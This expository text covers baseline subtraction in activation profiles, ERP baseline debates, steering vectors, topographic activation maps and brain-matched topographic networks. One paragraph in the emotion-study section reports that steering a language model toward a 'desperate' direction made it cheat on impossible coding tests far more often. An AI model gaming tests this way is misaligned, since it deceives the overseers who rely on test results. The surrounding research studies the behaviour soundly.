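The formulas give the same result if every input belongs to exactly one group and all groups are the same size. If the sizes differ, the largest group dominates the mean over all inputs. Suppose a data set contains 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs, and a unit has an average activation of 2 for cats and 6 for dogs:

| | Mean over all inputs | Unweighted mean of the groups |
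|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.4 | 4 |
| Normalized value for cats | −0.4 | −2 |
| Normalized value for dogs | +3.6 | +2 |
| Dogs minus cats | 4 | 4 |

If the baseline is the mean over all inputs, the unit's response to cats looks ordinary because the cats largely determine that mean. Using the unweighted mean of the two group means instead puts both groups equally far from the baseline.

With three or more groups, the choice of baseline can change the sign of a value. Suppose we replace the 100 dogs with 50 dogs averaging 3 and 50 horses averaging 6. The dogs' value is then +0.75 if we subtract the mean over all inputs (2.25), but −0.67 if we subtract the unweighted mean (3.67).

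Krug uses the unweighted mean by default, partly to avoid this dominance and partly to save computing time. The time saving matters only if the analyst averages a sample of each group. If the groups cover the whole data set without overlapping, the mean over all inputs is the mean of the group averages weighted by group size, which takes almost no extra computation.

The drawback of the unweighted mean is that small groups count as much as large ones, even though their averages are less stable. Errors in those averages affect the baseline for every group.

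The unweighted formula can also be written as

normalized NAP(G) = ((m − 1)/m) · [NAP(G) − mean of the other groups' averages].

With two groups, the normalized profile is half the difference between their averages. This makes it more like the difference wave in N400 research than like an ERP corrected with a pre-stimulus baseline.

### Why a feedforward network has no pre-stimulus period

A feedforward network passes each input through its layers once, from first to last. Before the input arrives, there are no activations to average. Nothing carries over from the previous input either, so there is no slow drift to remove. Recurrent networks, which feed some of their activations back into the next step, have a state before each new stimulus that a researcher could use as a baseline.

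Running a feedforward network on a blank input is a possible substitute. If all the inputs are zero, a unit in the first layer outputs f(b), which depends only on its bias b. But a blank picture is still a stimulus, and it may be unlike anything in the training data. In Krug and Stober's spectrograms, zeros would not represent silence.

An earlier part of the same recording would also be a poor baseline. In the speech recogniser, the activations just before a "t" include the response to the preceding vowel and possibly to the beginning of the "t" itself. Subtracting them would cause the same error that overlapping trials cause in an EEG experiment.

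Unlike an EEG baseline, which varies from trial to trial, a network's baseline is a fixed number b for each unit, or for each position in a feature map, and the program subtracts the same number from every group. It therefore cannot create a difference between two groups:

[NAP(A) − b] − [NAP(B) − b] = NAP(A) − NAP(B).

### The dispute over baselines in ERP research

ERP researchers disagree about how much of the baseline to subtract. LibreTexts' *Exercise Overlap* calls baseline subtraction essential in 99.9% of experiments because of slow drifts. *On high-pass filter artifacts (they're real) and baseline correction*, by Tanner, Norton and colleagues, also defends it. The paper replies to critics of their earlier work on high-pass filters, which remove slow changes from a recording. That work found that commonly used filter settings can distort ERPs and lead to false conclusions.

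Alday (2019), in *How much baseline correction do we need in ERP research?*, argues that subtracting the whole baseline is never the best option with modern statistical methods. The proposed alternative is to include the baseline in a regression:

voltage after stimulus = β₀ + β₁ · condition + β₂ · baseline voltage + error.

Traditional correction sets β₂ to 1, and omitting the correction sets it to 0. Alday estimates β₂ from the data instead, because the baseline is a noisy measurement. If its noise is unrelated to the noise after the stimulus, subtracting the baseline only adds noise.

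The benefit of subtraction depends on how closely the two are related. Suppose the noise before and after the stimulus has the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ. Subtracting a fraction β of the baseline leaves a variance of

σ² · (1 + β² − 2βρ).

Subtracting the full baseline leaves a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is less than the original σ² only if ρ is above 0.5. Subtracting a fraction β = ρ of the baseline leaves the least variance, σ²(1 − ρ²). The table gives the remaining variance as a multiple of σ².

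| Correlation ρ | No subtraction | Full subtraction | Best fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

When drifts are strong, the correlation is high and full subtraction works almost as well as the best fraction. Full subtraction may be worse than no subtraction if a filter has already removed most of the drift.

The regression works best with single-trial data and needs more of it than simple subtraction does. The researcher still has to choose the baseline period. A longer period gives a steadier mean but is more likely to include the response to the previous stimulus. Alday suggests a few hundred milliseconds for many experiments.

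The choice of baseline length has caused problems. *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension* repeated an earlier experiment with a 100-millisecond baseline. The original researchers then disclosed that they had used an unreported baseline of 500 milliseconds. The replication team reran its analysis with the longer baseline and reached the same conclusions.

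Other researchers avoid relying on a single choice of baseline. *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance* compares analyses with no baseline, a 200-millisecond baseline and a 400-millisecond baseline. For brain responses to a participant's own mistakes, it places the baseline before the stimulus, because brain activity just before the key press may already differ between mistakes and correct answers. *Discourse Context Immediately Overrides Gender Stereotypes during Discourse Reading* subtracts a baseline only for its plots and determines the amount of correction as part of the statistical analysis.

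Most of this dispute does not apply to artificial networks, since a fixed baseline adds no noise from trial to trial. But Alday points out that baseline correction changes the scalp map. It shifts each electrode by its own amount, whereas a new reference electrode shifts them all equally. If two electrodes both read 3 µV after the stimulus and their baselines are 0 and 2 µV, the corrected values are 3 and 1 µV. Subtracting a network baseline changes the pattern across units in the same way.

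### What the subtraction does to distances between groups

Krug illustrates the effect with three imaginary groups and two units. The group averages are (1.0, 1.2), (2.0, 1.0) and (1.4, 2.0). Subtracting their mean, (1.47, 1.40), gives the normalized profiles (−0.47, −0.20), (0.53, −0.40) and (−0.07, 0.60).

There are several ways to measure how far apart two profiles are. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the lines that connect them to zero:

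cosine distance = 1 − (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …) / (length of p · length of q).

It is 0 if the profiles point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. If no activation is negative, it cannot exceed 1. With the groups labelled A, B and C, the distances are:

| Pair | Euclidean distance, before and after | Cosine distance before | Cosine distance after |
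|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.020 | 0.084 | 1.499 |
| A and C | 0.894 | 0.004 | 1.290 |
| B and C | 1.166 | 0.121 | 1.685 |

Subtracting the baseline widens the range of cosine distances between the groups but leaves their order unchanged. Krug concludes that this makes the groups easier to distinguish by cosine distance, but the subtraction would produce most of the increase with any data.

Under the default baseline, the normalized profiles p₁ to p_G of G groups add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero. Writing out that square gives

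0 = (sum of the squared lengths) + 2 · (sum of p_g · p_h over all pairs).

If every profile has the same length r, the squared lengths add up to Gr². There are G(G − 1)/2 pairs, so

0 = Gr² + G(G − 1)r² · (mean cosine)

mean cosine = −1/(G − 1).

For three groups whose profiles have equal length, the mean cosine is −0.5, so the mean cosine distance is 1.5. The mean distance would be 1.11 for ten such groups and 1.02 for 60. Unequal lengths can lower the mean distance but cannot raise it above these values. The profiles in the example have slightly different lengths, and their mean distance is 1.49.

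With only two groups, the normalized profiles are exact opposites, so their cosine distance is always 2, the largest possible value. Suppose a researcher randomly divides the recordings of one phoneme into two halves. Their averages differ slightly by chance, and the cosine distance between them is close to 0. Subtracting the baseline raises it to 2, even though both halves contain the same phoneme.

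Krug also found larger and more varied cosine distances after subtraction in a digit classifier and a speech recogniser. The larger distances are expected for the reason above. The greater variation could reflect real differences, but it could also be due to chance, because small deviations determine the angles once the activity that all groups share is removed.

The subtraction can still compensate for cosine distance's insensitivity to overall activation strength. The profiles (1, 1) and (3, 3) have a cosine distance of 0, although one group activates both units three times as strongly as the other. Euclidean distance detects this difference with or without a baseline.

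Krug sorts groups by similarity using Euclidean distance. Subtracting the same baseline from every group does not change these distances, so it does not affect the sorting of unmasked profiles. It can affect the sorting if the program applies a different mask to each group after the subtraction, because the masked baselines then differ and no longer cancel.

### When cosine distance equals Pearson distance

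Krug states that, after the subtraction, cosine distance equals Pearson distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two lists of numbers. Calculating a correlation involves subtracting each list's own mean, so the two distances are equal if both lists already have a mean of zero.

The normalized profiles form a table with a row for each group and a column for each unit. The default baseline makes the mean of every column zero, so the claim is correct when comparing two units across the groups. In the example, the columns are (−0.47, 0.53, −0.07) and (−0.20, −0.40, 0.60), and both measures give a distance of 1.30.

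The claim fails when comparing two groups across the units, because the rows generally do not have a mean of zero. The row for A, (−0.47, −0.20), has a mean of −0.33. With only two units, Pearson distance depends only on which unit has the higher value in each row. It is 0 for A and C, which are both higher on the second unit, and 2 for the other pairs. The corresponding cosine distances are 1.29, 1.50 and 1.69.

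*Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* (Krug, Ratul and colleagues, 2022) uses cosine similarity to compare units across groups. This exactly equals Pearson correlation only when the baseline is the unweighted mean of the group averages, which makes each unit's values average to zero across groups. Subtracting the mean over all inputs doesn't ensure this when group sizes differ.

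### Adding or dropping a group

A normalized profile depends on which other groups are in the analysis. If the old baseline of a unit is b and a new group with an average of q joins G existing groups, the baseline rises by

(q − b) / (G + 1)

and every existing normalized value of that unit falls by the same amount. The values stay the same only if the new group's average happens to equal the old baseline.

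Suppose a fourth group with the averages (5.0, 3.0) joins the three in the example. The baseline moves from (1.47, 1.40) to (2.35, 1.80).

| | Three groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized profile of A | (−0.47, −0.20) | (−1.35, −0.60) |
| Normalized profile of B | (0.53, −0.40) | (−0.35, −0.80) |
| Normalized profile of C | (−0.07, 0.60) | (−0.95, 0.20) |
| Cosine distance, A and B | 1.50 | 0.26 |
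| Cosine distance, A and C | 1.29 | 0.19 |
| Cosine distance, B and C | 1.69 | 0.80 |

The first unit's response to B is now below the baseline instead of above it, and all three distances are much smaller, although the network's responses to A, B and C have not changed.

Krug uses this dependence to distinguish groups with similar profiles. Analysing these groups without the others makes their differences easier to see, because the baseline then contains what they have in common. For example, subtracting a baseline made only from vowels removes the activity that all vowels share and leaves what separates "a" from "e".

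Normalized values from two analyses are therefore comparable only if both use the same groups. Overlapping groups need care because an input in two groups contributes to the baseline twice.

### Concept directions in language models

Researchers use the same arithmetic to study language models, which predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the model passes a long list of numbers from layer to layer, called the residual stream. Averaging these activations over texts about a concept and subtracting a reference mean gives a direction for that concept:

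direction(c) = mean activation for concept c − reference mean.

The direction for a concept is a normalized profile for a group of inputs defined by that concept. In activation steering, researchers add a multiple of this direction to the model's activations as it processes a text and observe whether the model's output changes.

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, explain why the reference mean is necessary. They treat each activation from the target texts as the sum of three parts:

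xᵢ = αᵢf + b + vᵢ.

Here f is the direction of the concept, αᵢ is its strength in activation i, b is an offset present in all the model's activations, and vᵢ is variation specific to activation i. Averaging over many activations cancels the variation and leaves αf + b, where α is the mean strength. The mean activation over a sample of the model's training texts is approximately b, so subtracting it leaves αf.

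The offset can hide the concept completely. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged the activations of the language model GPT-2 XL over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then looked up which words best matched each average. Without subtracting a baseline, the same five words, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive", ranked highest for all three genres. After subtraction, the top words included "enchanted" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sports.

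They also steered another model, GPT-J, to carry out six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. In layer 15, subtracting the mean raised accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7%. It did not help in every layer, and differences in the offset between layers did not seem to predict which layers would benefit.

The derivation assumes that the variation vᵢ averages to zero. If the target texts are all short stories and the reference texts are not, the direction will also represent short stories. Using other short stories as the reference avoids this problem.

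Comparing two matched groups removes the offset and anything else the groups share. Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced in 2025, apply this approach to personality traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a persona vector is the difference between the mean activations of two groups, and subtracting it from a model's activations can suppress the trait.

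A large offset also makes steering effects hard to compare between models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) steered nine models towards several emotions at similar strengths. The increase in the target emotion's activation ranged from 16 to 7,591 across the models. The paper attributes much of this range to differences in how far the models' activations are offset from zero, rather than to how strongly the models represent emotions.

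### A study of 171 emotions

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic applied the method to the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics. They averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token onwards, then averaged over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all emotions.

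They also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral texts, to reduce the influence of features unrelated to emotion. Their main findings were similar without this step.

Related emotions such as fear and anxiety had similar directions, while joy and sadness had a negative cosine similarity. If the vectors for the 171 groups have equal length after the subtraction, their mean pairwise cosine similarity must be −0.006. Because this is close to zero, high similarities between related emotions must be balanced by negative ones elsewhere. But the subtraction does not determine that joy and sadness will be one of the negative pairs.

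The directions also depend on which emotions are on the list. If the list contained only unpleasant emotions, the baseline would include their shared unpleasantness, and subtracting the baseline would remove it from the direction for "sad".

To test whether the directions affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64. They converted its choices into Elo scores, best known as chess ratings. Activities that produced more activation along the "blissful" direction tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that produced more along the "hostile" direction tended to score lower (−0.74).

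Next, they added one emotion direction at a time to the activations for half the activities and left the other half unchanged. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if two activities start with equal scores and one gains 212 points, the model would choose it about 77% of the time. Across the 35 directions they tested, the effect of steering closely followed each direction's earlier correlation with the model's preferences (r = 0.85).

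Steering also changed how the model handled seven programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. When the researchers raised the strength of the "desperate" direction from −0.1 to +0.1, the share of attempts in which the model cheated rose from about 5% to about 70%. Adding "calm" had the opposite effect. This suggests that the content of the directions matters, because a general disturbance of the model would not explain opposite effects. However, the directions come from stories that the model wrote, and Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that the directions probably still contain some features of those stories that are unrelated to emotion.

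These methods have a different origin from Krug's profiles. Jorgensen and colleagues say they were directly inspired by research on word representations, where subtracting the mean had improved performance. Sofroniew and colleagues credit earlier studies of language models, where comparing mean activations is a standard technique.

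## Arranging units on a two-dimensional map

A normalized profile gives every unit one value per group. With 128 units and ten groups, a layer has 1,280 values, too many to compare by eye in a table. EEG researchers would draw such values on a map of the head, but units have no positions, and their stored order is arbitrary. Krug and colleagues therefore calculate a layout that places units with similar responses close together on a plane. They call the resulting picture a topographic activation map.

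### From profiles to a picture

The program makes the maps for one layer in five steps:

1. It calculates a normalized profile for each group. Together, these form the profile matrix, a table with one row per group and one column per unit.
2. It compares the columns and gives each unit a position, so that units with similar columns are neighbours.
3. It rescales the positions so that both coordinates run from 0 to 1.
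4. It colours each unit by its value for one group. White stands for zero, the strongest red for the largest absolute value and the strongest blue for the same value with a minus sign.
5. It fills in the colours between the units by linear interpolation, on a picture of 100 × 100 pixels.

The positions stay the same for all groups and only the colours change, so a reader can compare the maps for "3" and "8" place by place.

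Suppose three units have the following values for the digits "0", "1" and "2": unit A (2, −1, −1), unit B (4, −2, −2) and unit C (−1, 2, −1). The cosine similarity of A and B is 1, and that of A and C is −0.5. A layout based on cosine similarity would therefore put A and B together and C further away. B responds twice as strongly as A, but cosine similarity does not depend on strength. On the map for "0", B would be bright red, A a paler red and C pale blue.

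For a convolutional layer, the map shows each feature map as one point. The feature map's column in the profile matrix contains its average activation at every position for every group. With 13 × 13 positions and ten groups, the column would have 1,690 numbers. The layout uses all of them, but a point can have only one colour, so the program averages over the positions before colouring.

### Six ways to place the units

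Krug and colleagues compared six basic layout methods:

- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the two directions in which the columns vary most and uses them as the axes of the map. The result is like the shadow of a many-dimensional cloud of points.
- t-SNE converts the distances between columns into probabilities that two units are neighbours. It then moves the points on the plane until their probabilities match as well as possible.
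- UMAP links each unit to the units with the most similar columns, then arranges the points so that linked units are close together and others are further apart.
- A self-organizing map is a grid of positions, each with its own list of numbers. For each unit, the program finds the position with the most similar list and moves this list, and those of nearby positions, towards the unit's column. A layer of 128 units gets a grid of 12 × 12 positions. Units that end up at the same position go on a small circle around it.
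- A co-activation graph links the 7.5% most similar pairs, or about 610 of the 8,128 pairs in a layer of 128 units. The program joins any separate pieces and then treats the links as springs that pull units together, while all units push each other apart.
- Particle swarm optimization treats each unit as a particle that moves in small steps under the forces of all the others.

Krug and colleagues applied all six methods to a digit classifier, and each produced regions of similar activity. The self-organizing map split some groups of similar units into several regions, because nothing in its training prevents distant positions from having similar lists. t-SNE and UMAP left some areas crowded and others empty. In the t-SNE map for "0", interpolation spread the red of a small cluster into the empty space around it, so most units wrongly appeared highly active.

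### The forces in the particle swarm

The swarm has two aims, to bring similar units together and to spread all units evenly. It uses a separate force for each. The global force depends on d, the cosine distance between two units' columns, and on the largest such distance in the layer, d_max. The local force depends only on D, the distance between the two particles on the map:

global force = 1.5 · (1 − d / d_max³) − 0.5 · e^(−d/2)

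local force = 1.5 / (D + 1)³ − 15 · e^(−D/2).

The first term of each is an attraction and the second a repulsion, so a positive result pulls the particles together. Each particle moves according to its average force over all other particles. Over 1,000 steps, the program shifts the weight from the global force to the local one:

total force = ½ · (w_global · global force + w_local · local force)

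w_local = ½ · (1 + tanh(9t/1000 − 3)), w_global = 1 − w_local.

The weight of the local force starts at 0.002, reaches one half at step 333, and is almost 1 by step 700.

The local force is almost entirely repulsive. It is −8.9 at a distance of 1, −1.2 at 5 and −0.1 at 10, and it becomes a very weak attraction only beyond about 24. Crowded particles therefore push each other apart until they are roughly evenly spaced, which also gives the map its round outline.

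The global force should make dissimilar units repel each other, but the published formula hardly does this. If the largest cosine distance is 2, the global force is 1.00 between two identical units and 0.94 between two opposite units, so both pairs attract. Cubing the whole fraction, (d / d_max)³, would give −0.18 for the opposite units, so they would repel each other as described. The formula may contain a misprint. If the program uses it as printed, this would help explain why the swarm performed badly when it started from random positions.

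Krug gives a different reason for the bad performance: the two forces can interfere with each other and need careful balancing. The remedy was five hybrid methods, each of which starts from the layout produced by one of the other five basic methods and then applies only the local force. The starting method determines which units are neighbours, and the swarm evens out the spacing.

### Comparing the layout methods

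Krug and colleagues wanted maps that look like those in neuroscience, with a round shape, no empty areas and clear regions. The swarm and the five hybrids met these criteria best, so the researchers compared them numerically. As a baseline, they placed units at random and spread them out with the local force alone.

They used two small networks trained on the MNIST digits. One had a single inner layer of 128 units, and the other had two convolutional layers with 128 filters each. They calculated every layout 100 times from the same profiles and measured the quality of the maps in two ways:

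- They blurred each picture, or shrank it and enlarged it again, and calculated how much the pixels changed. Large, even patches change little. They repeated this with ten strengths of blur and ten sizes.
- They counted the connected red and blue regions of at least 10 pixels and calculated their average size. A few large regions counted as better than many small ones, although a single region covering the whole map would be useless.

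In the 128-unit layer, the hybrids that started from UMAP or t-SNE gave the best results, and the swarm with a random start was about as bad as the baseline. In the convolutional network, the UMAP hybrid was best on every measure, while t-SNE often did worse than PCA or the self-organizing map. Krug and colleagues therefore chose UMAP followed by the local force.

Krug's thesis repeated the comparison with more measures and found weaker support for this choice. Krug first drew several maps by hand, some clear and some confusing, and checked which measure ranked them as a person would. Neither blurring nor resizing did this well. The best was a new measure called size-weighted convexity. For each region, it multiplies the share of the disc that the region covers by the ratio

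length of a rubber band stretched around the region / length of the region's outline,

which is 1 for a region without dents. It averages these products over the regions of each colour, and then over the two colours. A disc with a red half and a blue half scores 0.5. If a narrow gap divides the red half into two quarters, the red score drops from 0.5 to 0.25 and the total to 0.375.

By this measure, UMAP was still best for the 128-unit layer, but PCA had the highest average for a convolutional network, where UMAP came second and produced the best individual maps. Krug kept UMAP because it worked well for both kinds of network. UMAP is also much faster than t-SNE. Calculating 100 layouts took 43 minutes with the UMAP hybrid and almost five hours with the t-SNE hybrid, compared with 2 minutes with the swarm alone.

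The scores varied widely between repetitions, even for the PCA hybrid, which starts from the same positions every time. Krug suspects that the swarm becomes unstable when two particles get too close and repel each other too strongly. The same set of profiles can therefore produce noticeably different maps, so a difference in shape between maps from two separate runs may not come from the network.

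### A clear map can be a poor description

These measures all rate how a map looks. They don't compare distances on the map with distances between the profiles, so they can't detect a layout that places units with dissimilar profiles together. Krug warns that a map can have high visual quality without giving useful information about the network, and two results in the thesis illustrate this.

For convolutional layers, Krug tried colouring each feature map by its highest value instead of its average. The highest value is usually well above zero, so almost the whole map turned red. These maps scored very well, and even random layouts often did, although the maps for different digits were hard to tell apart.

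When digits at random positions are not aligned, their averages are blurred, but their maps scored slightly higher than those of aligned or centred digits. Krug suspects this is because the less informative values formed larger, smoother regions.

A measure of the map's faithfulness would have to compare the map with the profiles. For example, a researcher could find each unit's ten nearest neighbours in the profile matrix and count how many are also among its ten nearest on the map. In a layer of 128 units, a random layout would preserve about 8% of them (10 out of 127). The researcher could compare the preserved share before and after applying the local force to see how much faithfulness the map loses when the units are evenly spaced.

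### Information lost in the layout

Even spacing removes information about how different the units are. Suppose UMAP places three units in a row at positions 0, 1 and 10, because the first two respond almost alike and the third responds differently. Spacing them evenly moves the middle unit to about 5, so the map no longer shows that it responds much more like the first unit than the third. But even spacing also makes the area of a patch roughly proportional to the number of units in it, which avoids the misleading red area in the t-SNE map.

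Some distances would be wrong even without this step. If a layer has ten sets of units, each responding only to a different digit, the profiles of all ten sets are equally different from each other. A plane has room for at most three points at equal distances, so the map must place some sets closer together than others. Rotating or mirroring the map leaves all the distances unchanged, so a position such as "top left" has no meaning of its own.

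Averaging a feature map loses the most information when a filter responds in only a few places. If a feature map has a value of 10 at one of its 169 positions and 0 at the rest, its average is about 0.06, so it gets the same colour as a feature map with 0.06 everywhere. Positive and negative values can also cancel out, so a white point may represent a feature map with strong responses.

Krug compared the average with the highest value, the value at the centre and the value at a random position. The central value worked no better than the average, even though alignment moves the most influential position to the centre. Krug kept the average because it is more common.

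Interpolation adds colours that belong to no unit. Showing the units as separate dots, as Krug and colleagues also do, avoids this.

### Why smooth regions are partly guaranteed

EEG researchers know the electrode positions before recording, so a smooth patch on a scalp map shows that nearby electrodes recorded similar voltages. In a topographic activation map, the program computes the units' positions from the same values it later displays as colours. It places units with similar values together, so neighbours have similar colours.

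This effect is complete with only two or three groups. Each unit's normalized values add up to zero, so with two groups they are v and −v, and arranging the units by similarity sorts them by v. One map runs from red to blue and the other is its reverse. With three groups, the third value follows from the other two, so a two-dimensional PCA layout loses no information, and each group's map is an even gradient from one side to the other. Profiles of random numbers would produce the same gradients in both cases.

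With ten groups, describing a unit takes nine numbers, but the map has only two dimensions. The first two principal components always contain at least 2/9, or 22%, of the variance between units. Random numbers would therefore still produce some smoothness, though much less than with three groups.

Random positions are a weak baseline because a layout based on similarity should produce smoother maps by any measure, whatever the data. A stricter comparison would shuffle each unit's values among the groups, calculate a new layout from the shuffled profiles and measure the smoothness of the resulting maps. Only smoothness beyond this level would point to organisation in the network's responses.

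Another remedy is to use separate data for the layout and the colours. A researcher could randomly split the inputs of each group into two halves, calculate the layout from the first half and colour it with profiles from the second. If the similarities in the first half were due to chance, the smooth patches would disappear.

However, patches can survive even when the groups do not differ, because units that respond alike to single inputs also deviate alike by chance. If a researcher randomly assigned pictures to ten groups, the layout from the first half would correctly put similar units together. These units would again have similar values in the second half, so the maps would still have smooth patches.

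To detect this, the researcher can colour the same layout with each half in turn and check whether a group's red and blue patches stay in the same places. If V is the variance of the true values across the units and E is the variance of the errors in each half, the expected correlation between the two maps is about

V / (V + E).

With V = 4 and E = 1, the correlation is 0.8. For meaningless groups, V is zero, so the correlation should be close to zero, however smooth the maps are. An untrained network could also pass this test, since its fixed random weights produce consistent responses to different digits. The test therefore shows that a pattern recurs with new inputs, but not that the network learned it.

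A harder test is to leave out a whole group, for example by fitting the layout on nine digits and colouring it with the tenth. The baseline must then come from the nine digits alone. If it includes all ten, each unit's value for the tenth digit is exactly minus the sum of its values for the other nine, so the data used to fit the layout already determine the values used to colour it.

### Learning the positions during training

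Researchers can also fix the units' positions before training, then train the network so that neighbouring units become similar. Krug and Stober (2019) tried this in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps*, before the calculated layouts. They arranged the filters of a speech recogniser in grids, 16 × 16 for layers with 256 filters and 64 × 32 for layers with 2,048. During training, an extra term encouraged each filter's weights to resemble those of the eight filters around it, with horizontal and vertical neighbours counting more than diagonal ones.

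The maps were still hard to read because the activations did not change smoothly from one filter to the next. Krug and Stober therefore replaced each value with the average of a 3 × 3 block. This creates patches of similar values in any data, because neighbouring blocks share six of their nine values. Even with random numbers, neighbouring averages would have a correlation of 6/9, or 0.67.

They then found the block that responded most strongly to each speech sound and generated inputs that excited its filters as much as possible. These inputs did not show the sound's typical pattern. One consonant activated many separate regions of the grid. The researchers concluded that the network had spread its features over too many regions. They suggested applying the constraint to activations instead of weights and penalizing similar filters that are far apart.

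Neuroscientists build such networks to explain the brain. In the visual cortex, neighbouring neurons often respond to similar things, such as lines at nearly the same angle, and some regions respond mainly to faces. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (Lu, Doerig and colleagues, 2025) introduced all-topographic neural networks (All-TNNs) to study how this order could arise.

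A convolutional network cannot have a similar map, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the picture. In an All-TNN, each unit sees only a small part of the layer below, as in a convolutional network, but learns its own weights. The units of each layer lie on a flat sheet. Training minimises

total loss = classification loss + α · smoothness loss,

where the smoothness loss is the average cosine distance between the weights of neighbouring units, added up over the layers. A larger α makes the weights smoother. The calculation treats opposite edges of the sheet as neighbours, so that the edges do not affect the result.

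### The cost in accuracy and the use of position

Lu and colleagues trained five copies of each network on 1.5 million photographs from 565 categories. They compared All-TNNs with convolutional networks and with locally connected networks, which are All-TNNs without the smoothness loss. They also removed a quarter of the units from some networks, either where neighbouring units preferred very different line angles or where they preferred similar ones. The last column gives the estimated energy that biological neurons would need for the same activity, relative to the locally connected network.

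| Network | Correct answers | After removal where preferences varied most | After removal where preferences varied least | Estimated energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 43.2% | not tested | not tested | 10.4 |
| Locally connected | 36.9% | 32.1% | 25.7% | 1 |
| All-TNN, α = 1 | 34.5% | 21.1% | 30.5% | 0.95 |
| All-TNN, α = 10 | 36.0% | 10.2% | 29.1% | 0.64 |
| All-TNN, α = 100 | 35.8% | 10.1% | 24.5% | 0.37 |

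Most of the drop in accuracy, 6.3 percentage points, comes from giving up shared filters. The smoothness loss lowers accuracy by another 0.9 to 2.4 points. The training method matters too. All-TNNs that first learned without category labels reached 41.0% accuracy, but Lu and colleagues also altered the training pictures more strongly in that case, which makes the comparison less clear.

The smoothness is expected because the training rewards it, but the loss does not specify which features form patches or where the preferences vary most, so these are findings. In the first layer, the preferred line angle changed smoothly across the sheet, and in the last layer there were clusters for faces, tools and places. The locally connected networks had no such clusters, so training on natural photographs was not enough to produce them. Preferences varied most in the centre of the sheet. When Lu and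 colleagues shifted all the training pictures towards the bottom right, the most varied region moved in the same direction.

The removal experiment shows that a unit's position on a learned map can predict its importance. With α = 10, accuracy fell to 10.2% when Lu and colleagues removed units from the varied regions, but only to 29.1% when they removed the same number from the uniform ones. Units in a uniform region largely duplicate each other, so the network can lose many of them. In the locally connected network, variety was nearly the same across the sheet and did not predict which units could be spared.

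Lu and colleagues made the weights of neighbouring units similar, rather than their activations. Units with similar weights respond alike, but so can units with quite different weights. For example, a unit that detects wheels and one that detects windscreens might both be active for pictures of cars. The weight similarity in an All-TNN does not favour placing these two units together, but a layout based on activations would put them together. A red patch on a topographic activation map can therefore contain units that detect different things which often appear together.

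### Maps in language models

In *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) placed the units of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a two-dimensional sheet. They trained the model to predict the next token, with an added loss that encouraged spatial smoothness. The units formed clusters that corresponded to groups of text with related meanings, and the researchers report that these clusters closely match the organisation of the brain's language system.

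*Topoformer* (2025) instead produces the order by restricting the connections between units. Its method also gave every layer a spatial organisation in a version of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, and performance did not drop significantly. Spatial organisation may therefore reduce performance less in a language model than in an All-TNN, which has to give up the shared filters that make convolutional networks effective for pictures.

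### Matching a model's map to a monkey's brain

If a network's map resembles the brain's, researchers should be able to use it to predict the effects of stimulating a particular place in the brain. Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* with two macaque monkeys that had grids of electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region that helps to recognise objects.

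The models were topographic deep artificial neural networks (TDANNs). A TDANN is a convolutional network whose units have fixed positions on a sheet, and its spatial loss concerns activations instead of weights. For many pairs of nearby units, the program calculates the correlation r between their responses to a set of pictures, and a closeness of 1 / (d + 1), where d is their distance on the sheet. The loss for a layer is

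spatial loss = 1 − correlation(r, closeness).

Suppose three pairs of units lie at distances of 1, 3 and 9, so their closeness is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. If their response correlations are 0.8, 0.3 and 0, the loss is 0, because response similarity rises linearly with closeness. If the correlations are reversed, so that the most distant pair is the most similar, the loss is 1.96. Correlations of 0.08, 0.03 and 0 would also give a loss of 0. The loss is therefore low when similarity declines with distance, even if neighbours are only slightly alike. Training adds a quarter of each layer's spatial loss to the main loss.

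To match the map to the brain, Mehrer and colleagues showed each monkey 4,000 computer-generated pictures and recorded the responses at the electrodes. From 43 trained models, they selected the combination of model and electrode grid in which the model best predicted the recordings. They then laid a simulated grid on the model's deepest layer and tried different positions and angles. At each placement, they correlated each simulated electrode's responses with those of its real counterpart and averaged the correlations over the 64 electrodes. The placement with the highest average correlation matched each real electrode to a position on the model's map.

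The researchers then ran the experiment in the model, simulating stimulation by raising the activity of units near the chosen electrode. The effect fell off exponentially with distance. For each electrode, they generated series of seven pictures that gradually changed in the way that most affected the recorded site. The model judged whether a picture was more like the first or the last in its series. Because the model always gives the same answer to the same input, they used 30 different series per site instead of repeated trials.

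The monkeys performed the same task and received a weak current through one electrode on half of the trials. In the first experiment, stimulation had a larger effect on the monkeys' choices where the model had predicted one, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.53 for the two monkeys. But on average, the choices did not shift significantly in the intended direction.

A second experiment allowed more candidate electrodes but included only one monkey, because the other's implants were failing. This time the monkey's choices shifted in the intended direction (p = 0.043). However, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was only 0.09, so the model no longer predicted which sites would work best.

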